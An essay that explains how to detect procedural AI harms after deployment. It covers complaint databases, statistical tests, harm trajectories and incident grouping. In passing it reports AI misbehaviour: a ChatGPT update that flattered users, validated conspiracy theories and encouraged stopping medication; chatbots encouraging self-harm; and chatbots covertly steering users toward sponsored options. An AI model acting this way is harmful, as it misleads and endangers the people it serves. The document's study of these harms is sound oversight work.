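Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) make a wider case for such databases in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. Under their proposal, people would report specific experiences with one system, an administrator would combine the reports over time, and certain results would trigger action. Individual reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, and combining them makes it harder for a company to dismiss each one as a fluke.

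Dai, Raji and colleagues' main example is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users complained online that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts on Twitter worked as a crude count of how many people had noticed the problem. Around the same time, Reddit users described relatives who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, but these accounts did not lead to a similarly rapid change. Many serious defects, such as a sentence missing from a letter, would make dull posts.

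Dai, Raji and colleagues also contrast VAERS with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). VAERS staff look for side effects that people report unusually often. The CFPB passes each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. The researchers know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in the complaints. This may understate the database's influence. Jacobs (2026) writes in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers* that complaints have helped investigators, regulators and reporters spot problems.

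In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts, calling them a "less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences". This objection is fair when complaints are used to estimate how common a problem is, but weaker when they are used to look for patterns, since even biased reports can be informative if there is a plausible limit on the bias.

Two smaller projects had more visible effects. Mozilla's browser extension RegretsReporter collected examples of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of them, and that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm because of the findings. FairFare pools pay data from ride-hailing drivers to find out whether companies underpay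 them. Its figures helped drivers organise and contributed to legislation.

Whether reports lead to action depends partly on who runs the database. A developer can correct its own system quickly, but it can also hide the results. An outside group can use publicity or a lawsuit, but it can't change the system and may run out of money. UberCheats, an earlier tool for checking drivers' pay, no longer exists. A hospital or agency that buys a system is somewhere in between, because it can change how its staff use the product and put pressure on the vendor.

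The administrator also has to design the report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four things to settle: which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the results. For procedural harms, the choice of event matters most. For example, the administrator could ask whether the letter explained how to challenge the decision, which an auditor can check. Asking whether the decision was unfair would attract complaints about correct refusals.

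### Unequal access, missing appeals and hidden steering

The method is best suited to detecting unequal access, because a person can report a bad experience without knowing that others had a better one. The bank's customer only has to say that the chatbot didn't answer her question.

But the obstacle that causes the harm may also prevent the report. Suppose the chatbot sends 6% of fluent writers and 8% of halting writers to a help page, as in the earlier example. If 20,000 of the bank's 100,000 customers write halting English, it sends 4,800 fluent writers and 1,600 halting writers there. If 1% of these fluent writers complain, but only 0.5% of the halting writers manage to fill in the English complaint form, the bank receives 48 complaints from fluent writers and eight from halting writers. Halting writers are 20% of customers but send only 14% of the complaints, so the chatbot seems to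 treat them better than average.

Even if both groups complained at the same 1% rate, customers with halting English would send only 25% of the complaints. This is 1.25 times their share of users, so a test with β = 1.75 would not detect the gap. With β = 1, ten groups and the best possible bets, the test would need about 620 complaints, which would take almost a million customers to collect. A paired test could find the same gap with a few thousand conversations per version. Because reports require so many more customers to confirm a suspected gap, they are more useful for finding one that nobody suspected.

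The administrator must also know each group's share of users, which a bank probably can't supply for people who write halting English. Mengesha and colleagues compare this to epidemiology, where researchers often have to study an infection without knowing how many people have encountered it.

The test detects only disparities between groups, which is its main weakness when the harm is a lost chance to contest a decision. If the benefits agency's letters never mentioned an appeal, every group would lose the same safeguard, and each group's share of reports would match its share of claimants. The test would detect nothing, even though the agency had wronged all 20,000 people it refused.

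Choosing different groups can partly solve this problem. Dai, Gradu and colleagues point out that groups needn't be demographic, and could consist of people who received the same batch of a medicine. The agency could group its claimants by letter template. Suppose it uses four templates equally often and only one omits the appeal information. If every valid report about the omission came from people who received that template, they would be 25% of the claimants but send 100% of those reports, a ratio of 4.

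This wouldn't work if most claimants received the bad template. If 60% of claimants received it, they could send at most 100% of the reports, so their over-representation couldn't exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67. A test with β = 1.75 could never flag them.

Hidden steering is the hardest form to detect because most people never notice it, as in the bookshop experiments by Salvi and colleagues. If a chatbot is better at persuading one group without arousing suspicion, that group may send fewer reports because the steering works.

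Asking people about an effect they can notice would help somewhat. RegretsReporter asked about regret, which people can report without knowing how YouTube chose the videos. Collecting data is better still, because people can contribute without noticing anything. Kiva lenders could submit the lists of loans they saw, as FairFare's drivers submit their pay, and researchers could then look for unexplained differences in the order of the loans. This could reveal the pattern, but not the site's purpose.

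### Organised and false reports

The sequential test can show that a flagged group is probably over-represented among the reports, but it can't show that the reports are true. In the betting example with ten groups, the administrator starts with $1 and needs $100 to flag a group. If λ stays at 0.5, 17 consecutive reports from the same group are enough, because 1.325¹⁷ is about 120. A small campaign could therefore set off an alarm. A company could also hide a real disparity by arranging for reports from people in other groups.

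Recent complaints to the CFPB suggest how large such distortions might become. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the agency received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. Complaints about credit reporting rose from 150,000 in 2019 to 5 million in 2025, according to *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (PYMNTS, 2026). The agency attributes the rise partly to credit repair companies, social media influencers, AI tools that act for consumers, and businesses that dispute accurate information to raise credit scores.

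The totals don't show how many of these complaints were false. An influencer who tells followers to complain may prompt thousands of baseless reports, but may also reach people with real errors on their files who didn't know they could object. Organised reporting can be legitimate, as when a human rights group complained about Uber on behalf of 171 drivers.

Checks against abuse can also deter honest people. The CFPB now requires people who complain to give both a mobile phone number and an email address. NCLC, an American consumer law group, objects in *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* that this makes it harder to get help, and that the agency hasn't explained how it will recognise abuse. The CFPB says it is also considering a category that companies could use when a person seems to be abusing the process. Companies would then have a say in which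 complaints against them look abusive. If people in one group are less likely to have a phone or an email address, an identity check that requires them will also lower that group's share of reports, which could hide a disparity.

A few people can account for a large share of reports even when everyone is honest. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors' feedback on software that writes up medical appointments. Only 55 of 470 doctors left written comments, which covered 467 of 50,123 appointments, and one doctor wrote 151 of the comments. A cluster of 67 comments about sleep medicine apparently came from a single specialist. The researchers could conclude that the software had made mistakes in sleep medicine, but not that it was worse there than in other specialties.

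The sequential test treats each report as independent, so 151 comments from one doctor would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Counting each person once would limit the distortion from enthusiasts and clumsy campaigns, but it would do little against an organiser with many real clients.

### Getting more out of reports

Making reporting easy isn't enough. The doctors could comment inside the scribe software, but did so for fewer than 1% of appointments. A bank could instead ask a random sample of customers, in their preferred language, whether the chatbot had answered their question. The sample would include people who would never have complained on their own, although some would still ignore the question.

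Comparing a system with its own past can reveal a defect that affects everyone. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Its sequential test checks whether a topic has become at least 5% more common than it was before monitoring began. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy began to rise soon after OpenAI released the GPT-4o model in May 2024. The test could have raised an alert on 29 October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged any such effect.

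The date depends on how well the software recognises the topic. The test never raised an alert about therapy when it used categories learned from the first 16 weeks of posts. People who post on Reddit are also unrepresentative, and they post about what interests them. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, at least 30% of the complaints about the change involved emotional attachment or support, although such uses made up only about 2% of ChatGPT messages. The posts may be a better guide to how much people cared about the change than to how many it affected. This approach also detects only changes, so it would miss an agency whose letters had always omitted the appeal.

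Comparing two systems can remove some of the uncertainty about over-reporting. Suppose customers with halting English are over-represented by 1.75 at one bank and by 1.25 at another. If their tendency to complain, relative to other customers, is the same at both banks, it cancels out:

1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4.

Their relative risk is then 1.4 times as high at the first bank. For a defect that affects everyone, an investigator could compare total complaints per 10,000 customers, but the bank with the more visible complaint form would look worse.

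A more ambitious remedy is to estimate reporting rates separately. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, did this for problems such as damaged street trees, using repeated reports of the same problem. The first report establishes that the problem exists, and later ones show how readily people report it:

reporting rate = further reports / total time the problems remained open after the first report.

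If ten fallen trees each stay in place for five days after the first report, and residents send 25 more reports, the reporting rate is 25 reports over 50 tree-days, or one report per tree every two days. This can be calculated without a separate record of when the trees fell. In New York, residents of downtown Manhattan reported similar problems three times as fast as residents of Queens, and rates were higher in areas with more income, more college graduates and a larger white population. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) found in simulations that allowing for such differences made it significantly easier to tell where the problems really were.

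The method could work for shared obstacles, such as a broken online form or a congested phone line, because many people encounter them, just as many people can see a fallen tree. Usually only one person sees a refusal letter, so for letters an agency could use a defect it has already discovered. Suppose its records show that 4,000 native English speakers and 1,000 other claimants received the bad template, and that 40 of the native speakers and two of the others complained. The reporting rates were 1% and 0.2%, so each later complaint from a non-native speaker should count for about five times as much as one from a native speaker. Two complaints are too few for a precise estimate, and people may report a confusing letter more readily than a rude chatbot, but an estimate from the agency's own claimants is a better starting point than assuming that everyone complains at the same rate.

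## Units, denominators and thresholds for a usable count

The figure of 5,000 defective letters a year for the invented benefits agency was an assumption. A real investigator would have to estimate the number, most reliably from a random sample of files. Suppose the agency has corrected some of its templates, and an investigator randomly samples 400 of the next year's 20,000 refusals. She finds 60 letters without intelligible reasons and 24 that don't mention the right to appeal, including 12 with both defects. The same letter-writing software produced all of them.

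### Four figures from one sample

Adding 60 and 24 gives 84 defects. Only 72 people received them, because the 12 letters with both defects appear in both totals. Each sampled letter represents 50 refusals, so the agency produced about 84 × 50 = 4,200 defects, which affected about 72 × 50 = 3,600 people.

Another sample would have given a slightly different answer. The affected share is 72/400, or 18%, and its standard error is

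√(0.18 × 0.82 / 400) = 1.9 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 14.2% to 21.8%, or roughly 2,850 to 4,350 people.

About 24 × 50 = 1,200 claimants got no notice of the appeal. Suppose 10% of the people who do get notice appeal, and 40% of those appeals succeed. The missing notices then cost

1,200 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 48 reversals.

This estimate assumes that the 1,200 would have appealed and won at the same rates as the others, and that none of them learned about the appeal some other way. If they had more complicated claims and would have won 60% of their appeals, the loss is 72 reversals. If they would have appealed only half as often, it is 24. The estimate also rests on 24 letters, so even if the assumption is right, sampling error gives a range of about 29 to 67. The agency could replace the assumption with evidence by finding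 the 1,200 people, offering them a late appeal and counting how many win.

Suppose the retired driver and the cleaner were both among that year's claimants, and that the cleaner's letter at least gave a reason.

| Figure | Question it answers | The driver | The cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,200 defects | How many times did the agency fail to provide a safeguard? | Counts twice | Counts once |
| 3,600 people | How many claimants did the agency wrong? | Counts once | Counts once |
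| About 48 lost reversals | How many claimants would have won an appeal they didn't know about? | Doesn't count | Counts once |
| One faulty system | How many things does the agency have to repair? | The same system | The same system |

Officials need the 3,600 to send out corrected letters and the 48 to budget for unpaid benefits. The denominator for the 3,600 should be the 20,000 refused claimants, not everyone who applied, because successful applicants could not have received a refusal letter.

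Hospitals already report harm in several units from one set of records. *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* (Griffin and Resar, 2009) recommends tracking injuries per 1,000 patient days, injuries per 100 admissions, and the percentage of admissions with any injury. An admission with three injuries adds three to the numerator of each rate but counts only once in the percentage. The rate per patient day also adjusts for length of stay, since a longer stay gives more opportunity for something to go wrong. A bank has a similar choice between counting bad chatbot replies per conversation and per customer, since someone who uses the chatbot every day has more chances of getting one.

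### A monitoring question for each form of harm

Mengesha and colleagues suggest writing out a question before counting, in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject, O the opportunity, R the risk event and T the timeframe. They adapted the idea from a similar formula that medical researchers use to specify the patients, treatment and outcome they want to study. Each form of procedural harm needs its own question.

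| Form | Monitoring question | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access | Among customers who write halting English and ask the bank's chatbot about a fee, how many does it send to the general help page per month? | Chat logs |
| Unexplained steering | Among travellers who ask a booking chatbot for a flight when a sponsored one is available, how many get a sponsored suggestion without being told so, per month? | Chat logs and the company's list of sponsors |
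| Lost chance to contest | Among claimants whom the agency refuses, how many get a letter without intelligible reasons or without notice of the appeal, per year? | A random sample of letters |

The bank also has to ask its question about fluent writers, because only the gap between their rate and the other group's measures unequal access. The booking chatbot's rate should include only conversations in which a sponsored flight was available. The others can't contain this kind of steering, so including them would make the rate look too low. The agency's question covers only letters, so the agency would need another for claimants who know they can appeal but can't get through to the appeals office.

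The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately and grades the evidence for each. The highest grade goes to direct measurement from an authoritative source, and the agency's random sample would probably qualify. The next goes to an estimate that combines partial sources, such as a failure rate from a paired test and a rough number of chatbot users from a survey. If no such sources exist, experts can suggest a plausible range. If the top of that range is more than a hundred times the bottom, or the experts can't agree, the analyst should abstain. The final result deserves no more confidence than the weaker of the two estimates.

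### Rising harm and rising exposure

Comparing two periods shows whether harm grew faster than exposure. If H is harm and E is exposure,

change in harm per exposure = (H₂ / H₁) / (E₂ / E₁).

Mengesha and colleagues combine this with the change in exposure to give four trajectories.

| | Harm per exposure is rising | Harm per exposure is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure is rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
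| Exposure is falling | Concentrating | Receding |

Their main example is conversations in which American users discuss suicide or self-harm with a chatbot. They estimate that there were about 4 million of these in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of 1.7, so the rate of harm fell from 60% to 33% and the trajectory is "mitigating".

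That conclusion depends heavily on tests by one company, OpenAI, which had published how often its models gave undesired responses in difficult conversations about self-harm. The researchers applied those rates to every chatbot. The fall from 60% to 33% is therefore OpenAI's reported improvement, averaged over the months in each year. Ordinary conversations probably go better than the difficult ones in OpenAI's tests, so 4 million may well be too high. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in their estimates, "mitigating" got a weight of only 58.6%, and "unclassifiable" got 31.6%.

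The evidence on self-driving cars is better because American companies must report crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage more than tripled, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5. "Mitigating" got a weight of 91%.

Wrongful arrests after a false facial recognition match are closer to a procedural harm, since officers have often failed to check the match properly. The researchers declined to estimate a rate for these arrests. Campaigners had documented about two cases a year, and seven federal agencies had made about 60,000 searches over several years, but state and local police make most searches and nobody keeps a full count of theirs. Declining to estimate is still useful because it shows which records police forces would have to publish before anyone could calculate a rate.

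A trajectory does not measure the absolute amount of harm. Suppose the benefits agency refuses 30,000 people the following year and wrongs 4,500 of them. Its rate has fallen from 18% to 15%, so the trajectory is "mitigating", but the agency has wronged 900 more people than the year before.

Stable harms are also a problem for the version of the method that allows for uncertainty. It counts a change of less than about 5% as flat, and the result is "unclassifiable" if either exposure or harm per exposure is flat. An agency that refused 20,000 people and wronged 3,600 of them every year would get that label even if its records were perfect. Analysts should therefore report "no change" separately from "not enough data".

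### Combining unlike defects

Suppose a neighbouring agency leaves reasons out of 5% of its refusal letters and the appeal notice out of 12%, with 2% of letters lacking both. An investigator who wants to know which agency is worse could use a weighted index:

index = share without reasons + w × share without appeal notice,

where w is how much worse a missing notice is than missing reasons.

| Per 100 refusals | Original agency | Neighbouring agency | Which looks better |
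|---|---|---|---|
| Letters without reasons | 15 | 5 | Neighbouring |
| Letters without appeal notice | 6 | 12 | Original |
| Index with w = 1 | 21 | 17 | Neighbouring |
| Index with w = 3 | 33 | 41 | Original |
| People with at least one defect | 18 | 15 | Neighbouring |

The ranking reverses when w passes 1.67, where 15 + 6w equals 5 + 12w. The investigator can't determine what w should be by collecting more data. The cleaner lost money because of a missing notice and would probably want a high value. The driver had no case to appeal, so he might care more about learning why the agency refused him.

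Reversals like this are common in practice. Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2018), in *The problem with composite indicators*, warn that different weights might give a hospital almost any rank. One American safety index weighted harms by how common they were, and so gave pressure ulcers 18 times the weight of hip fractures after surgery. In *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings Using the Current Technical Specification* (2022), the same researchers recalculated the official star ratings of 3,339 American hospitals, which gave a weight of 22% to each of four groups of outcomes and 12% to the process of care. Equal weights moved the average hospital by only 2.6 percentile places but changed 24.5% of the star ratings. Varying the weights along with other reasonable choices changed about half of them.

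Changing the weights in an AI benchmark sometimes reorders the systems and sometimes has little effect. In *Dual Exam* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from sixth place to second when the researchers weighted four subject areas equally instead of weighting every test item equally, although GPT 6 Astra came first both times. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), tripling the weight of one category at a time left the ranking fairly stable. The review *Composite measures of quality of health care* describes a similar split among hospital studies. An investigator therefore has to test whether the weights affect the ranking of the systems she is comparing.

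Using equal weights (w = 1) is still a judgment about severity, because it treats a missing reason as exactly as bad as a missing appeal. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for the governance of robots, calls equal weights a neutral default. Barclay and colleagues disagree, and they have the better argument. NHS England gave its survey questions equal weight because it had no objective evidence for other weights, but it had no such evidence for equal weights either.

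An ordinary average can also hide a total failure behind a good score. If an agency always gives reasons but never mentions the appeal, its average score is 50%, the same as for an agency that provides each safeguard half the time. A geometric average, the square root of the two scores multiplied together, gives the first agency zero and the second 50%. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) reports that its country rankings were sensitive to both the type of average and the weights, particularly in the middle ranks.

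Publishing a separate rate for each safeguard avoids having to weight them. Readers comparing two agencies can see that one is worse at giving reasons and the other at mentioning appeals, and decide which matters more to them. But 20 separate rates are hard to read, and managers could draw attention to whichever had improved.

Counting people with at least one serious defect gives a single figure with an obvious meaning, and American food-aid reviews already count faulty cases this way. The weighting is less obvious, because all serious defects count equally and the rest count for nothing. The original agency looks worse, at 18% against 15%, if either defect counts as serious, but better, at 6% against 12%, if only a missing appeal notice does. Barclay and colleagues criticise a measure of cancer surgery outcomes for a similar problem, since it scores a patient zero for any bad outcome, whether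 a few extra days in hospital or death.

It is probably best to publish the separate rates along with the number of people affected by at least one serious defect, and to define "serious" before anyone opens a file. An investigator who must also publish a ranking could follow *EmbodiedGovBench* by calculating it under at least three sets of weights and flagging any reversals in rank.

The agency shouldn't decide alone what counts as serious. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ranking unlike harms on one severity scale involves value judgements, and that deaths and property damage fit such scales more easily than diffuse harms. Affected people can help make these judgements. The software in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) let participants set their own fairness thresholds, combine measures and write rules about how a model should use its inputs.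 Claimants could do something similar for letters, perhaps with help from an adviser, because many people have never had to appeal and might underestimate the importance of the notice.

### One report for one cause

One report could cover all 3,600 people, since the same software wrote their letters. DORA, the EU law that makes banks combine computer incidents with one root cause, has detailed rules for this kind of grouping. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), most financial firms must check every month for recurring computer incidents. They must treat a group of small incidents as one major incident if all of these conditions hold:

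- The incidents happened at least twice within six months.
- They have the same apparent root cause.
- Together they meet the test for a major incident.

The usual test is whether the incidents affected critical services and passed at least two thresholds. One threshold is DORA's limit of 10% of clients or 100,000 clients, and another is a duration of more than 24 hours. A firm that doesn't know how many clients were affected must estimate the number. According to the regulation, a series of minor incidents with one cause can be a sign of serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

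These rules don't cover benefit letters, but the agency would pass both thresholds if they did. Its defective letters reached 18% of refused claimants, and even the lower confidence limit, 14.2%, is above 10%. Its single report should include the estimates of 3,600 people affected and 48 lost reversals. A database that recorded the report as one incident would have to keep those numbers with it, because otherwise the faulty system would look no worse than a single misprinted letter.

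A grouping rule can still exclude procedural harm, depending on its details. A similar EU rule for cloud companies and other digital services (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) groups recurring incidents only if together they meet a test of financial loss. The driver lost no money, so his case would add nothing to that total.

Organisations may also disagree about the root cause. An agency that wanted to stay below a threshold could count each version of its template as a separate cause. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents by technical, capability or contextual causes, with different time limits. The contextual category might cover Missouri's phone lines, where a staff shortage caused the problem and no single component had failed.

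### Alarms that respond to change

Grouping works less well for a chatbot that gives some customers slightly worse answers all the time. For such harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest tolerance-based monitoring, which comes from finance. Financial firms compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, regulators would watch for abnormal changes in a harm's severity and distribution as well as its rate.

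Companies would first have to agree on categories, so that one company's "unanswered question" meant the same as another's. They would then have to measure continuously, because most published figures come from one-off studies. Regulators could set tolerances only after both steps. Without them, each company would in effect choose its own baseline.

English hospitals use control charts to tell an abnormal change from ordinary variation. According to the NHS's *Making data count The Essentials*, about 99% of results should fall within a chart's limits if nothing has changed. Suppose the benefits agency checks 400 letters a month and normally finds defects in 18% of them. Limits three standard errors from the average would be

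18% ± 3 × 1.9 points, or about 12% to 24%.

A month at 26% would trigger an investigation, but one at 21% would not. The NHS also looks for runs of results on one side of the average, because seven in a row would happen by chance only about once in 128 times. A lasting rise to 20% would seldom cross the upper limit but would eventually produce such a run. If the agency saved money by checking only 100 letters a month, the limits would widen to roughly 6% and 30%, and the defect rate could rise by half without reliably triggering a monthly investigation.

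The agency would also need separate charts for different groups of claimants, because the overall defect rate could stay at 18% while the defects shifted towards people who read English poorly.

Whoever sets the baseline can hide a change by moving it. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019) gives the example of a clinic that started texting patients to reduce missed appointments. An analyst included the latest seven weeks in the baseline, which lowered the average from 20 missed appointments to 18.9 and made a real improvement look like ordinary variation. When the analyst instead used only the 16 weeks before the texts began, the improvement was visible. The same mistake could hide a deterioration at the agency, because recalculating the average after defects rose would make the higher rate look normal. The guide advises recalculating only after a sustained change with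 a known cause. When a harm has got worse, also requiring an outsider's approval would be safer.

### Injustice that never changes

The most serious objection to tolerance-based monitoring is that it would never flag a constant injustice. If its defect rate stayed at 18% for ten years, the agency would wrong about 36,000 people without recording an abnormal month, but an agency whose rate rose from 1% to 3% would have to report itself.

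Gomez and colleagues look at changes because an authority can't use an alarm that never stops to decide when to act. This is a good argument for having an alarm that responds to change, but not for making it regulators' only trigger. Gomez and colleagues themselves list harm that crosses a fixed threshold as a possible trigger. One of their financial precedents, the Bank of England's impact tolerances, also relies on a fixed point at which disruption becomes intolerable.

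The NHS charts avoid this objection because they show separately whether a process has changed and whether it can meet its target. If the agency's target were at most 2% defective letters, its chart would show no significant change, but it would also show that the agency will consistently miss the target, because its whole normal range of 12% to 24% is above 2%. In another NHS example, the number of patients who fall is stable, and up to 20 falls a month would not be unusual. The next question in the guide is whether that level is acceptable.

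Setting the target is fairly easy for letters. The law may require every letter to give notice of an appeal, and software can print the same paragraph 20,000 times, so the target should be close to zero defects. Setting one for a chatbot is much harder, because nobody has agreed how large a gap between fluent and halting writers is tolerable. A regulator could use the best comparable chatbot as the standard, but that would achieve little if every bank bought the same model.

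Another option is to require the agency to report any known defect that it hasn't corrected within 90 days, whether or not the defect is becoming more common. The longer an injustice persisted, the stronger the case for escalating it would become. This rule would cover only known defects, so the agency would still have to sample its letters to find others.

### Box-ticking and trivial defects

The agency could reduce its count of 1,200 missing notices to zero by adding a sentence about appeals that hardly anyone would read. Comparing the defect rate with what claimants do would help expose this. If 10% of people with a proper notice appeal, 1,200 newly notified people should file about 120 appeals. If they file only 12, the new sentence probably isn't working. But the number of appeals shouldn't become a target, or the agency could meet it by encouraging hopeless ones. A test of whether claimants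 understand the letter would be harder to manipulate.

The agency could also reduce its count by persuading people to withdraw their claims before it refused them, because a withdrawn claim has no refusal letter to check. The investigator should therefore sample withdrawn claims too.

The agency may also be tempted not to measure some things. The American hospital ratings have averaged only the measures each hospital reports, and Barclay and colleagues note that hospitals reporting on more areas of care score systematically worse. They can't tell whether that difference is real or comes from the method. If the agency's score worked the same way, the agency could improve it by not recording how many callers gave up on its appeals line. An agency that has no figure for an important safeguard should have to disclose that publicly.

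Trivial defects can make a count useless even if nobody is cheating. Suppose the investigator adds an out-of-date logo to her checklist and finds one on 200 of the 400 letters. The estimated total rises from 4,200 defects to 14,200. The agency could then cut the total by 70% by updating the logo, without helping any claimant. Medical error reports have a similar problem. Griffin and Resar cite research suggesting that 90 to 95% of reported errors cause patients no harm.

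The investigator should count a defect, even one that looks small, if the item on her checklist is a safeguard that the agency owes the claimant. One wrong digit in the appeals office's phone number is a smaller error than an old logo on every page, but it could stop thousands of people from appealing. The agency owes claimants a working phone number but not a current logo, so the wrong digit belongs in the count, even for people who, like the driver, would have lost their appeals.
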